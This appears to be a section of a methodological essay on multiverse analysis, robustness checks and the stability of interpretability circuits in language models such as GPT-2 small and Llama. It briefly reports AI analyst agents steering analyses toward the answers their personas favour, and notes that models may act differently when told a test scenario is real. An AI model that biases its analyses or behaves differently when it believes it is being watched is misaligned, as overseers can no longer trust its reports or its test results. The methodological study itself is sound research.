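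Ganslmeier and Vlandas have the better case on samples and measures. The effect of unions in Western Europe is a different estimand from their effect across all rich democracies, so someone who makes a claim only about Western Europe can ignore the second. But a reversal outside Western Europe is evidence against a theory that is supposed to hold in all rich democracies.

In *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, Prallon (2026) offers a less all-or-nothing approach for regression studies. She treats robustness checks as deliberately biased regressions and proposes a "robustness radius", which measures how far their estimands are from the main estimand after accounting for sampling error.

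### Seven hard cases from AI research

tpmorris, in *Many analyses*, a blog post on statistics, gives three conditions for a relevant sensitivity analysis. It must have the same estimand as the main analysis, it must be able to give a different answer, and the analyst must be unsure which answer to bet on if they differ. The faulty answer parser in the institutes' maths test fails the last condition, since nobody would bet on a parser that misses correct answers. Fixing it was a Type N decision.

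The condition about estimands is harder to apply to language models, because most changes to a prompt or an intervention at least slightly alter the quantity being estimated. Such a change can still be a fair test if the claim covers both the original and the altered quantity.

| Change | Quantity before | Quantity after | Fair test of the claim that |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed for drawing prompts | Average effect of a head over one kind of prompt | The same average | the head matters on prompts of this kind |
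| Paraphrased prompt | Refusal rate for one wording | Refusal rate for another wording | the model refuses this request however the user phrases it |
| Value from another input in place of mean ablation | Score when later layers receive the head's average output | Average score when they receive its output on some other prompt | the task depends on this head |
| Stronger noise in the corrupted input | How much one clean activation restores after mild damage | How much it restores after severe damage | this layer supplies the answer |
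| Different tokens for the same task | Faithfulness on sentences with one list of names | Faithfulness on sentences with another list | the circuit handles indirect objects in general |
| Open question in place of multiple choice | Chance of picking the right answer from a list | Chance of producing it unaided | the model knows the answer |
| Telling the model the scenario is real | Rate of a behaviour in the scenario | Rate in the scenario plus that assurance | the model behaves this way in real use |

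A new seed does not change the estimand when it only controls which prompts or answers the analyst samples, so it is a clear Type E decision. If the seed sets the initial weights of an SAE, changing it produces a different dictionary of features. This is a fair test of the claim that the language model represents praise along the direction of a "praise" feature, but not of the claim that one particular dictionary contains that feature. If the seed sets the initial weights of the language model itself, training produces a different model, which can be used to test a claim about how such models generally develop but not a claim about GPT-2 small as released.

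When paraphrasing a request, the natural quantity to estimate is an average over the ways people might word it, with each paraphrase as one draw. Analysts still have to decide whether two wordings make the same request. Adding "for my chemistry class" gives the model a reason to help, so a lower refusal rate would be a response to new information. Changing the names in the indirect-object task raises a similar problem. Using other one-token names is close to a Type E change, but a name that the model splits into several tokens changes the task, because the answer is no longer one token.

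Mean ablation can give a different result from substituting values from other prompts. Let $a$ be a head's output and $f(a)$ the model's score given that output, with everything else fixed. Mean ablation measures $f(\mathbb{E}[a])$, while substituting values from other prompts measures $\mathbb{E}[f(a)]$. These are equal if $f$ is linear, but generally differ otherwise. Suppose the head outputs $+1$ on half the prompts and $-1$ on the other half, and later layers use only the square. Substituting a value from another prompt then changes nothing, because the square is always 1. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, a value the head never produces, which changes the square to 0 and makes the head look important.

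Substituting a value from a sentence where Mary and John have swapped roles may push the model towards "John", so the measured loss combines the effect of removing the original signal with the effect of adding a misleading one. For the broad claim that a task depends on a head, whether to use substitution looks like a Type U decision, and analysts should report the results with and without it separately. Substitution is irrelevant to the claim that a circuit has a faithfulness of 87% under mean ablation, because that claim already specifies the method.

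Noise strength also helps define the quantity being estimated. Some patching studies corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its words, then copy back one activation from the uncorrupted run. Weak noise leaves little to restore, while very strong noise gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. Changing the noise strength slightly is a reasonable check if it stays within the range that reliably removes the answer. A claim that a layer supplies the answer should hold throughout that range, but it need not hold when the noise barely affects the model or disrupts it completely.

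Changing multiple-choice questions to open ones can lower a model's score even if its knowledge stays the same. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 70% on multiple choice and 60% on open questions. The raw scores are not equivalent, but the change can still test whether the model knows the answers if the analyst corrects for guessing and trusts the grader of the open answers.

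Telling a model that a scenario is real is an experimental treatment, so a change in behaviour does not make the original measurement wrong. Safety depends on how the model behaves in ordinary use, which neither version measures directly. The model may not believe the assurance, and users rarely give one. However, if the behaviour changes a lot, a developer can no longer assume that the rate measured in the test applies in real use.

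### Narrow and broad claims

A claim has to hold under changes that stay within the conditions it covers. A narrow claim about the indirect-object circuit would be that a set of 26 heads recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on particular sentence templates with mean ablation. That claim has to hold for new samples of the same kind of prompt. Calling the heads "the circuit for indirect object identification" is a broader claim, which also has to hold for other names, sentence structures, ablation methods and performance measures. The word "the" implies that there is only one such circuit, so a different circuit that worked equally well would count against the claim.

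The claim "This model is safe" is broader still. It covers every language, wording, tool and user, as well as situations nobody has thought to test. If a claim has to hold in every condition, each added condition is another chance for it to fail. With 20 conditions and an independent 95% chance of holding in each, it has only a 36% chance of holding in all of them. A claim about an average is less sensitive to a change in one condition. A model's average refusal rate over ten languages may barely change while its rate in one language changes a lot, but readers then learn little about that language from the average.

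Researchers could make almost any finding stable by narrowing the claim after seeing where it fails. The narrower claim may be true but useless to a developer deciding whether to release the model. If researchers set the claim's scope in advance, readers can see whether it was narrowed later. Short and colleagues recommend registering the specifications and the reasons for them before the analysis.

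A reader commenting on Jessica Hullman's *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about her paper with Rohrer and Gelman, thinks multiverses are mainly useful for checking conclusions that are too broad. The reader would rather have researchers state the assumptions of a single analysis than run many analyses of the same data. That would take less work, but a list of assumptions does not show which of them the result depends on.

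## How multiverse analysis works and what it can show

In 2011 the behavioural scientists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn argued that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data lets researchers present almost anything as statistically significant. Their paper became famous, but some people cited it for the opposite of what it argued. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) begin their retrospective by quoting a 2012 article that cited the paper to defend a small sample, on the grounds that a larger one might have produced a false positive.

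Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken added that the same problem can arise when a researcher runs only one test, if they chose it after seeing the data and might have chosen another had the data looked different. They called this the garden of forking paths. An ordinary p-value doesn't account for the other tests the researcher might have run, so it understates the risk of a false positive.

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) introduced multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalysed research that had linked women's fertility to their religiosity and political attitudes. For the first of its two studies, they listed five data-processing choices with 5, 2, 3, 3 and 2 options, which makes 180 combinations. They dropped 60 as inconsistent, for instance because they used one measure of cycle length to decide whether to exclude a woman and another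 to date her cycle, which left 120 datasets. The original analysis had found an effect on religiosity with p = 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 datasets gave a significant effect.

Economists had been reporting results under many sets of control variables since the 1980s. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) extended this practice to every kind of analytic choice and added a standard plot and a significance test for the whole set of results.

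Other researchers gave one dataset to many teams and let each analyse it independently. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 project in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In a later project, 73 teams studied immigration and social policy. The factors the organisers identified explained only 2.6% of the variance in the results, according to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026). In a multiverse analysis, by contrast, the analyst designs the set of analyses and can calculate how much each choice in that set contributes to the variation in results, but not the effect of choices left out.

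### Is model A safer than model B?

An invented case shows the procedure. A developer has 400 harmful requests and wants to know whether model A is safer than model B.

The analyst first sets a rule for turning each specification's result into a conclusion. Here the result is the percentage of B's replies that are harmful minus the percentage of A's that are. A difference of at least 2 points means "A is safer", −2 or lower means "B is safer", and anything in between means "no clear difference". Without this rule, the analyst could decide after seeing the results which ones count as agreeing.

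The next step is to list the choices and the options for each. Short and colleagues suggest drawing on the literature, on experts or on crowdsourcing. The developer settles on four choices:

- three prompts (the bare request, the request with a polite introduction, and the request inside a story);
- two answer formats (one paragraph or full length);
- two judge models, X and Y;
- two exclusion rules (keep all 400 requests or drop near-duplicates).

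These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. The three prompts belong in one multiverse because the claim is meant to cover all three ways of asking.

The analyst then removes invalid or redundant combinations. For example, Simonsohn and colleagues would not include both log(x+1) and log(x+1.1), because they are nearly the same transformation. If one of the answer formats had been multiple choice, a program could have read off the chosen letter, so using two judges for that format would have added only duplicates, leaving 18 distinct specifications. If the list is too long to run in full, the analyst can run a random subset.

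Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. Registering a single analysis stops researchers from picking a favourable one later, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable analysis would have led to a different conclusion. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole set of reasonable analyses instead.

Running the set may take less work than its size suggests. The developer needs only six batches of replies from each model, one for each pairing of prompt and format, because both judges can grade the same replies and the exclusion rules only change which replies count. The table gives the invented results in percentage points, averaged over the two exclusion rules. Keeping all the requests adds half a point to each figure, and dropping near-duplicates subtracts half a point.

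| Prompt | One paragraph, judge X | One paragraph, judge Y | Full length, judge X | Full length, judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 6 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Polite introduction | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Story | 1 | 1 | 2 | −4 |

A specification curve plots the 24 results in order, from −4.5 to 7.5, with marks under each point showing which options produced it. The median is 3.5. The marks show that the 12 lowest results are exactly those that come from either the story prompt or judge Y's grades of full-length replies.

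Of the 24 specifications, 13 show A to be safer, nine show no clear difference and two show B to be safer, so the modal share is 54%. If the developer had asked only whether A's rate of harmful replies was lower than B's, the answer would have been yes under 21 specifications, a modal share of 88%. The modal share therefore depends heavily on how the developer words the conclusion.

Because each combination appears exactly once, the analyst can also work out how much of the variation comes from each choice:

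$$\text{share of choice } j = \frac{\text{variance of the average results for the options of } j}{\text{variance of all the results}}$$

The results for the three prompts average 5, 4 and 0, which gives a variance of 4.67. The variance of all 24 results is 10.42, so the prompt accounts for 45% of it. The judge accounts for 22%, the answer format for 10% and the exclusion rule for 2%. The remaining fifth comes from an interaction between judge and format, where the judges agree on one-paragraph replies but differ by 6 points on full-length ones.

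These shares depend on the options in the grid. Without the story prompt, for example, the prompt's share would drop from 45% to 4%. The shares also don't establish which option is best, but they help the developer decide what to check. The obvious next step is to have people grade some full-length replies. If their grades agree with judge X's, the developer can discard judge Y's grades for full-length replies, and A is safer in 13 of the remaining 18 specifications. If they agree with Y's, the developer can discard X's instead, which leaves A safer in eight specifications, B safer in two and no clear difference in eight.

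### Why 24 results are not 24 pieces of evidence

The 24 specifications all use the same 400 requests, and many of them grade the same replies, so their results are not independent. If those requests happen to suit model A, all 24 results will shift in its favour. Treating the 21 positive results out of 24 like coin tosses would give a p-value of about 0.0003, but that calculation assumes independence.

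Suppose each result has a standard error $\sigma$ of 2.3 points, and the errors of any two have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.8. The standard error of the average of $N$ results is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}.$$

For 24 results this is 2.1 points, hardly better than for a single result. If the results were independent, it would be 0.5.

Simonsohn and colleagues get around this problem by shuffling the data. One of their examples is a study that claimed hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of the 1,728 reasonable specifications they identified, 1,704 gave an estimate in the predicted direction. To see what would happen if names made no difference, they shuffled the names among the storms 500 times and ran every specification on each shuffled dataset. The specifications are so similar that most estimates from any one shuffled dataset tend to have the same sign. Compared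 with these datasets, the agreement on direction in the real data was not statistically significant (p = 0.156).

They also tested two other summaries of the curve. The median estimate was 1.63 extra deaths (p = 0.459). Thirty-seven specifications were individually significant, but 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets had at least that many, so p = 0.85.

The result in their second example, a field experiment, held up better. Fictitious job applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer calls from employers in all 90 specifications, and the difference was significant in 85. The joint test of the number of significant results gave p < 0.002. Even unanimous agreement on direction was again weak evidence on its own (p = 0.125).

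The developer could do the same by tossing a coin for each request and, on heads, swapping the labels "A" and "B" on all the replies to it. Repeating this many times, and recomputing the 24 results each time, shows how the curve would look if the labels didn't matter. This requires no further calls to the models because the replies and grades already exist.

For data without random assignment, the equivalent test uses a form of bootstrap. In the supplement to the published version of *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) simulated data with no real effect and analysed them with five regressions of a type unsuited to such data. Each regression gave a significant result more than 40% of the time, but the joint tests did so only about 5% of the time, as they should.

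A low joint p-value is evidence against there being no effect at all. It doesn't show which specifications are right, and it could come from both judges being lenient towards model A's writing style.

In *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) treat the specifications as a fixed list rather than a sample, and attach no probability to how often a result occurs. They represent each specification by a whole distribution instead of a single estimate, then measure the distances between these distributions. Two specifications with the same estimate but very different uncertainty therefore count as different.

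### What Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman accept and reject

Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses of multiverse analysis: reflection and critique, persuasion, and inference. Among them, Gelman helped name the method, Rohrer has used specification curves in her research, and Hullman has worked on software for multiverse analysis.

They have the fewest doubts about using multiverse analysis for reflection and critique. A critic can take a published study, vary the choices its researchers might plausibly have made differently, and check whether the finding holds. Even changing the estimand can be fair, since researchers who never pinned down their question might have done the same. But a multiverse built around one team's habits is a poor way to answer the team's original question. In the fertility research, better measurements of ovulation and relationship status would have helped more than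 many analyses of the same poor measurements.

Rohrer used a multiverse analysis to persuade readers in a study of birth order and narrow personality traits, such as willingness to take risks. For almost all the traits, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference. The specification curve also showed readers which specifications someone could pick to claim a difference.

A multiverse analysis does not persuade readers who object to its specifications. One group ran a specification curve on three datasets on teenagers and concluded that any link between digital technology and well-being was small. Critics ran their own on the same data, looking at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association. Researchers can also choose not to report a multiverse analysis that does not support their conclusion.

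Rohrer and colleagues worry most about inference, where researchers use a multiverse to work out what is true. Inference requires specifications with a coherent estimand and some agreement about which ones to include. Jessica Hullman sees no reason to expect that agreement to be easier to reach than agreement on a single analysis. Running every combination of control variables only leaves the causal assumptions behind them unstated.

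Their main warning is that the proportion of specifications that agree on a conclusion is not the probability that it is correct. Some specifications may be better than others, and similar ones tend to agree whether they are right or wrong. In the invented case, five of the 13 results that favour model A come from judge X's grades of full-length replies. If judge X misreads those replies, the five results are no evidence for A.

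The alternative is to treat every result from a justified specification as possible, however rare. The developer can then say only that the difference lies between 4.5 points in B's favour and 7.5 in A's, before allowing for sampling error. This is cautious but not very informative, and a single bad specification can widen the range. Rohrer and colleagues find it understandable that authors and readers fall back on counting, given how much journals value confirmation.

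They still think the method is worth having. They compare it to the textbook standard error of a proportion, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which ignores problems such as non-response and misclassification but is still a useful baseline if you don't take it too literally.

### The case for using it anyway

Simonsohn and colleagues concede much of this in advance. They agree that only experts can decide which specifications are reasonable, that experts will disagree, and that no list will be complete. They argue that the usual alternative is worse, because papers typically report one to twenty specifications, chosen by someone with an interest in a publishable result. Selecting a whole family of analyses without anyone noticing is harder than selecting one.

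The joint test also avoids misreading a proportion as a probability, because it compares the curve only with curves from data in which the effect is absent. A curve can sometimes settle an argument without resolving the disputed choices. After the hurricane study appeared, the journal published four critiques, which objected to how the study handled outliers and property damage. But even with the original storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant, so readers could judge the finding fragile whether or not they accepted the critiques.

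The joint test is useful for checking whether the data show any effect at all. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to know how much safer model A is, because it doesn't identify which of the 24 estimates to believe.

### Multiverses run by AI agents

Listing and programming the alternatives used to take a lot of work, and AI agents can now do most of it. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts three datasets: the football data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a US election survey. They fixed the hypothesis and the estimand for each dataset but left the rest of the analysis open. They used four language models and five personas, ranging from one that considered the hypothesis implausible to one explicitly encouraged to search for supportive results. A separate AI auditor read the transcripts and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%).

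The analyses that passed the audit still varied widely, and in the election data they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The most confirmation-seeking persona found support for the hypothesis 34 percentage points more often than the most sceptical one in the election data, and 66 points more often in the programming trial. The audit only narrowed the gap between personas. Telling the agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect.

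Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that an agent's beliefs alone could change the results of its analysis. They gave agents opposing views on four questions and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the gap in results between agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with those views. A gap also appeared when the researchers had randomly broken any link between immigration and attitudes in the data.

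A likely reason Miao and colleagues' result differs from Bertran and colleagues' is that each of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 models over ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and then chose one model to report. The personas' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged in later ones, and the final choice widened the gap.

Readers would struggle to spot this in a finished report. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of the reports, and most of the human reviewers agreed with it on 31 of the 40 reports sampled. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so anyone who wants a particular answer can afford to keep trying.

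Written reports also omit some of the choices. Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE, a system that reconstructs analysts' decisions from their code, and applied it to 204 AI and 19 human analyses of the football data. It identified 317 forks, or points where the analyses differed. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the report.

Only 17 of the forks were "pivotal", meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and those analyses split substantially over what to do. The choices made at those 17 forks predicted the AI analysts' verdicts moderately well, with a cross-validated R² of 0.26. ForkSCOPE also depends on judgement calls. Repeated runs of the step that groups decisions into forks produced between about 281 and 317 forks from identical input, but in a separate rebuild, every fork that more than ten analyses had reached appeared again.

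Miao and colleagues want to turn the agents into a safeguard. They collected 4,392 specifications of the immigration question that had passed review, from agents with positive, negative and neutral views, at a total cost of about $100. They then used these as a reference distribution for published results. For a reported result $t_0$, they define the m-value as

$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\},$$

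where $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the reference distribution. A low m-value means that few of the agents' analyses gave a result as extreme as the reported one. If human analyses were typical draws from this distribution, 5% of them would have an m-value below 0.05. The actual figure was 13.5%, and 40% among the statistically significant ones.

Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting, but human researchers may analyse data differently from agents. The reference distribution also mixes estimands, because it combines answers to different questions about immigration. Specifications that measured the existing number of immigrants mostly gave negative results, while those that measured new arrivals tended to give positive ones.

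An unusual result can be correct. In the invented case, the result of −4.5 has an m-value of 2/24, or 0.08, which is tied for the lowest in the set. It could still be the most accurate of the 24 if judge Y grades full-length replies correctly and users mostly ask through stories.

The reference distribution depends on the personas, the model and the reviewer that produced it. Rebuilding it with a different company's agent gave very similar m-values, which suggests that the results may not depend much on the choice of agent. But a reference distribution costs only $100, so a researcher could build ten and publish the one that makes a favoured claim look typical. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose the exact prompts they gave their agents, as they would code and data, so that others can see what the agents were told to look for.

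## How circuits change with the data and the settings

Researchers can run a language model on a prompt, alter one edge (a connection between two components) and measure exactly what changes. Uncertainty arises when they combine many such measurements to infer a circuit for a whole task. Méloux and colleagues treated that step as statistical estimation and tested how much the resulting circuits depend on the prompts and the settings.

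### From edge scores to a circuit

Take a clean prompt $x$, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a corrupted version $x_{\text{corr}}$ with a third name in place of the second "John". Let $M_e(x)$ be the signal that edge $e$ carries on prompt $x$, and let $Y(x, m)$ be the logit difference when the model reads $x$ but the edge carries $m$. The edge's score for this pair is

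$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x)).$$

The first term comes from the patched run and the second from the ordinary one. If patching the edge lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.1, the score is −0.4.

A circuit is supposed to explain a task and not just one sentence, so the estimand is the edge's average score over all pairs of this kind. Researchers estimate it with the average over the $n$ pairs they have:

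$$\hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x_{\text{corr},i}).$$

They then apply a cut-off that keeps the edges whose averages are furthest from zero, and prune any edge that no longer lies on a path through the circuit.

Exact scores are too expensive for most models, so researchers usually approximate them. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates every edge's score from two forward runs and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the gradient $\nabla_e Y$, the rate at which the result changes as the edge's signal changes. EAP multiplies this by the size of the change:

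$$S \approx (M_e(x_{\text{corr}}) - M_e(x))^\top \nabla_e Y(x).$$

EAP estimates the effect of patching an edge by extrapolating in a straight line from the clean prompt, and the estimate fails where the true relationship bends. Suppose an edge's signal is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the result rises one-for-one with the signal until the signal reaches 2, then stays flat. Patching the edge lowers the result by 2. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

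Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, a method they call EAP-IG (for integrated gradients). With their default of five points, and a signal that changes linearly with the input, the gradients in the example are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the score becomes $-4 \times 0.4 = -1.6$, much closer to the true value of −2.

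Approximate scores can predict exact ones poorly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's approximate scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in exact scores ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP was still better on average, over three tasks, than a slower automated method at recovering circuits that people had found by hand.

Because of the cut-off, small errors in edge scores can produce different circuits. Suppose five edges, A to E, have average scores of 0.90, 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, and the analyst keeps the top three, A, B and C. A new sample of prompts moves C down to 0.49 and D up to 0.50. The circuit is now A, B and D, and the Jaccard index between the two circuits is 0.5. If C was the only edge feeding the head that B leaves from, pruning removes B too, and the index falls to 0.25.

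### What happened when the data changed

Méloux and colleagues used three tasks: indirect object identification; subject–verb agreement, in which the model should follow "The keys" with "are" and not "is"; and greater-than, in which the model should complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's newer Llama 3.2 1B, one of which Meta had tuned to follow instructions.

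For GPT-2 small on two of the tasks, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's approximate scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over many prompts removes much of this variation, so it does not necessarily make a circuit unstable. But even if the error shrinks to 10% of the mean, it is still far too large to rank 0.50 above 0.49 in the five-edge example. A circuit's stability therefore depends on how noisy each score is and how many edges have scores near the cut-off.

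The team ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, on fresh datasets from the same prompt generators, and on paraphrased prompts. The mean Jaccard index was 0.56 under the bootstrap, 0.79 on fresh data and 0.80 under paraphrase. The table breaks down these averages. "Error" is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Bootstrap: error, Jaccard | Fresh data: error, Jaccard | Paraphrase: error, Jaccard |
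|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 21%, 0.42 | 24%, 0.74 | 22%, 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 21%, 0.33 | 18%, 0.51 | 17%, 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 66%, 0.39 | 15%, 0.86 | 16%, 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 69%, 0.34 | 22%, 0.76 | 18%, 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 11%, 0.67 | 3%, 0.88 | 1%, 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 80%, 0.66 | 77%, 0.80 | not tested |
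| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 75%, 0.69 | 74%, 0.77 | not tested |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 8%, 1.00 | 6%, 1.00 | not tested |

The three averages do not cover the same cases, because the team did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. For the five combinations that went through all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on agreement is less impressive than it looks, because that circuit has only one edge under the default settings.

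The bootstrap gives much less overlap than fresh data, which is odd because a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new samples. The two should give similar results if the datasets are of similar size and kind. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. That would not explain why the error of the Llama circuits on indirect objects drops from 66% to 15%. Something else probably differed between the two tests, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.79 is weak evidence about which kind of change matters more.

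Some of the instability comes from the approximation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives each gradient along the path equal weight, even if the edge's signal barely moves in one stretch and jumps in the next. Their alternative weights each gradient by how far the signal actually moves:

$$\sum_{k} \nabla_e Y(x^k)^\top \left(M_e(x^{k+1}) - M_e(x^k)\right),$$

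where $x^k$ are the points between the corrupted and the clean input. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits. The new score gave an overlap as high as EAP-IG's or higher, with circuits that matched the full model about equally well.

Even with a better score, circuits still differed when the sentence structure changed. Wu and colleagues looked for the circuit GPT-2 small uses for subject-verb agreement, separately for each of 1,000 sentences written from templates such as "The keys next to the cabinets" and "The keys that the man". The circuits fell into two groups by template, with a great deal of overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Noise in the scores of single sentences cannot explain the low overlap between groups, because it would have reduced the overlap within them too.

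This complicates the reassuring figure of 0.80 for paraphrase, which leaves out the agreement task. It also suggests another source of instability. If different templates use different edges, a circuit from a mixed dataset is a blend, and its borderline edges will depend on how many prompts of each kind the sample happens to contain. (Whether two such circuits are really different mechanisms is a separate question.)

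### Would these circuits pass a predictability check?

Under Yu and Kumbier's procedure, an analyst discards methods that predict badly before checking whether the rest agree. By that standard, the bootstrap results for four of the eight combinations should not count, because the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% to 80% of inputs. When circuits mostly fail to do what the model does, differences between their edges provide little information about the model.

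One likely reason for the high errors is that many of the circuits were tiny. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of a model's edges that recover at least 85% of its performance, which means roughly 325 to 650 edges for GPT-2 small. When Méloux and colleagues varied the settings on Llama Instruct, the indirect-object circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and errors of 69% to 82%. Size doesn't fully explain the errors, because one circuit for the untuned Llama had 448 edges and its output still differed from the model's on 59% of inputs.

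Removing the circuits with high error does not remove the instability, however. If the analyst accepts only errors below 25%, which is itself a judgement call, four of the bootstrap results remain, with Jaccard indices of 0.33, 0.42, 0.67 and 1.00. Their average is 0.47 without the single-edge circuit, which scored 1.00, while the four results that fail the threshold average 0.52. So the circuits that match the model reasonably well were no more stable than those that don't. The two Llama circuits for agreement had fairly high overlap despite the worst errors in the table.

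Méloux and colleagues' tentative threshold of 0.8 for the mean index also needs care with circuits this small. If two circuits of $n$ edges differ by one swapped edge, their index is $(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is 0.71 for six edges. Two circuits of equal size with eight edges or fewer must therefore be identical to reach 0.8, while two 500-edge circuits can have 55 edges swapped and still reach it. Under the bootstrap, the single-edge circuit is the only one of the eight combinations that reaches the threshold.

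### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also held the data fixed and varied the method. They compared EAP with versions of EAP-IG, combined scores by sum or median, and patched in corrupted or mean values. They then compared each circuit with a typical one from the same group. For Llama Instruct, the lowest overlap index was 0.086 on the greater-than task and 0.071 on the indirect-object task. They describe the greater-than circuit with the lowest index as almost disjoint from the typical one.

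Much of this comes from differences in circuit size. The greater-than comparison sets a circuit of 10 edges against one of 28, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36. A value of 0.086 means they share three edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 0.01 edges on average, even if drawn from only GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. The lowest index for the untuned Llama, 0.016, comes from comparing its 448-edge circuit with a seven-edge one. The index would have this value if the larger circuit contained all seven edges.

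The results for GPT-2 small are harder to dismiss. On the indirect-object task, one version of EAP-IG returned a circuit of 5 edges and another returned one of 20. The two circuits share only one edge, yet their outputs differ from the full model's on 10% and 11% of inputs. On the agreement task, a circuit of 21 edges and a circuit of one edge share none, and their error rates are 5% and 6%. In both tasks, changing the settings changed most or all of the circuit's edges but left its error rate almost the same. The test may also be too easy, since one edge out of 32,491 seems very little to reproduce 94% of the model's answers. Comparing these error rates with those of random circuits of the same size would help show whether it is.

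Some edges do recur. When the team varied several choices at once for GPT-2 small on greater-than, only 464 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits, and the most common one appeared in 92% of them. *CIRCUS* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Edges that survived all 25 combinations of settings had about 70 times the average influence of edges that appeared in just one. We would expect this from a cut-off, because the strongest edges score far above it and small errors only change whether edges near it are included.

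In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise instead of a changed name. The circuits they found in GPT-2 small changed as they raised the noise strength from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at about 0.2. Some change is legitimate, because stronger noise is a different test of the model. But a researcher who picks one strength by convention might pick 0.2, and the team recommends reporting results over a range of strengths.

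They acknowledge that they tested only EAP and its relatives, on three tasks with clear rules, and could compute exact scores only for GPT-2 small. They argue that other methods will have similar problems, because any method that looks for a small circuit has to average noisy scores and then choose which edges to keep. That argument seems right, but we can't predict from it how large the problems will be.

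### The same circuit under different tests

Two years earlier, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had kept the circuit fixed and changed how they tested it. They listed six choices that define an ablation, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what value to substitute, and whether to ablate at every token. The seven earlier studies they reviewed all combined these choices differently.

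Their main case was Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects, with its faithfulness of 87%. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% when the test was also limited to the token positions in the original claim. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name over the wrong one by a larger margin than the full model does. Under some other combinations of settings, scores fell below zero, which means the circuit favored the wrong name.

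The circuit's score also depended on whether the percentage was computed before or after averaging over prompts. If the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.6 and 0.5, averaging first gives $2.05/2.05$, or 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 90% and 500%, which average to 295%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit, with a few prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent. They were concerned that the circuit matched the model only on average.

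Wu and colleagues later showed that the most extreme values arise mainly on prompts where the full model has almost no preference. Dividing by such a small preference turns a small gap between circuit and model into a huge percentage. This explains the outliers, but not the differences between ablation methods.

Those differences remain even when nobody disputes how the model works. Miller and colleagues used a tiny model that other researchers had built from a known program. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The edge counts as part of the circuit if researchers replace its signal with zero, which destroys that information, but not if they replace the signal with its value from another input, which changes nothing. Miller and colleagues concluded that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies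 the ablation.

### Keeping only the edges that survive resampling

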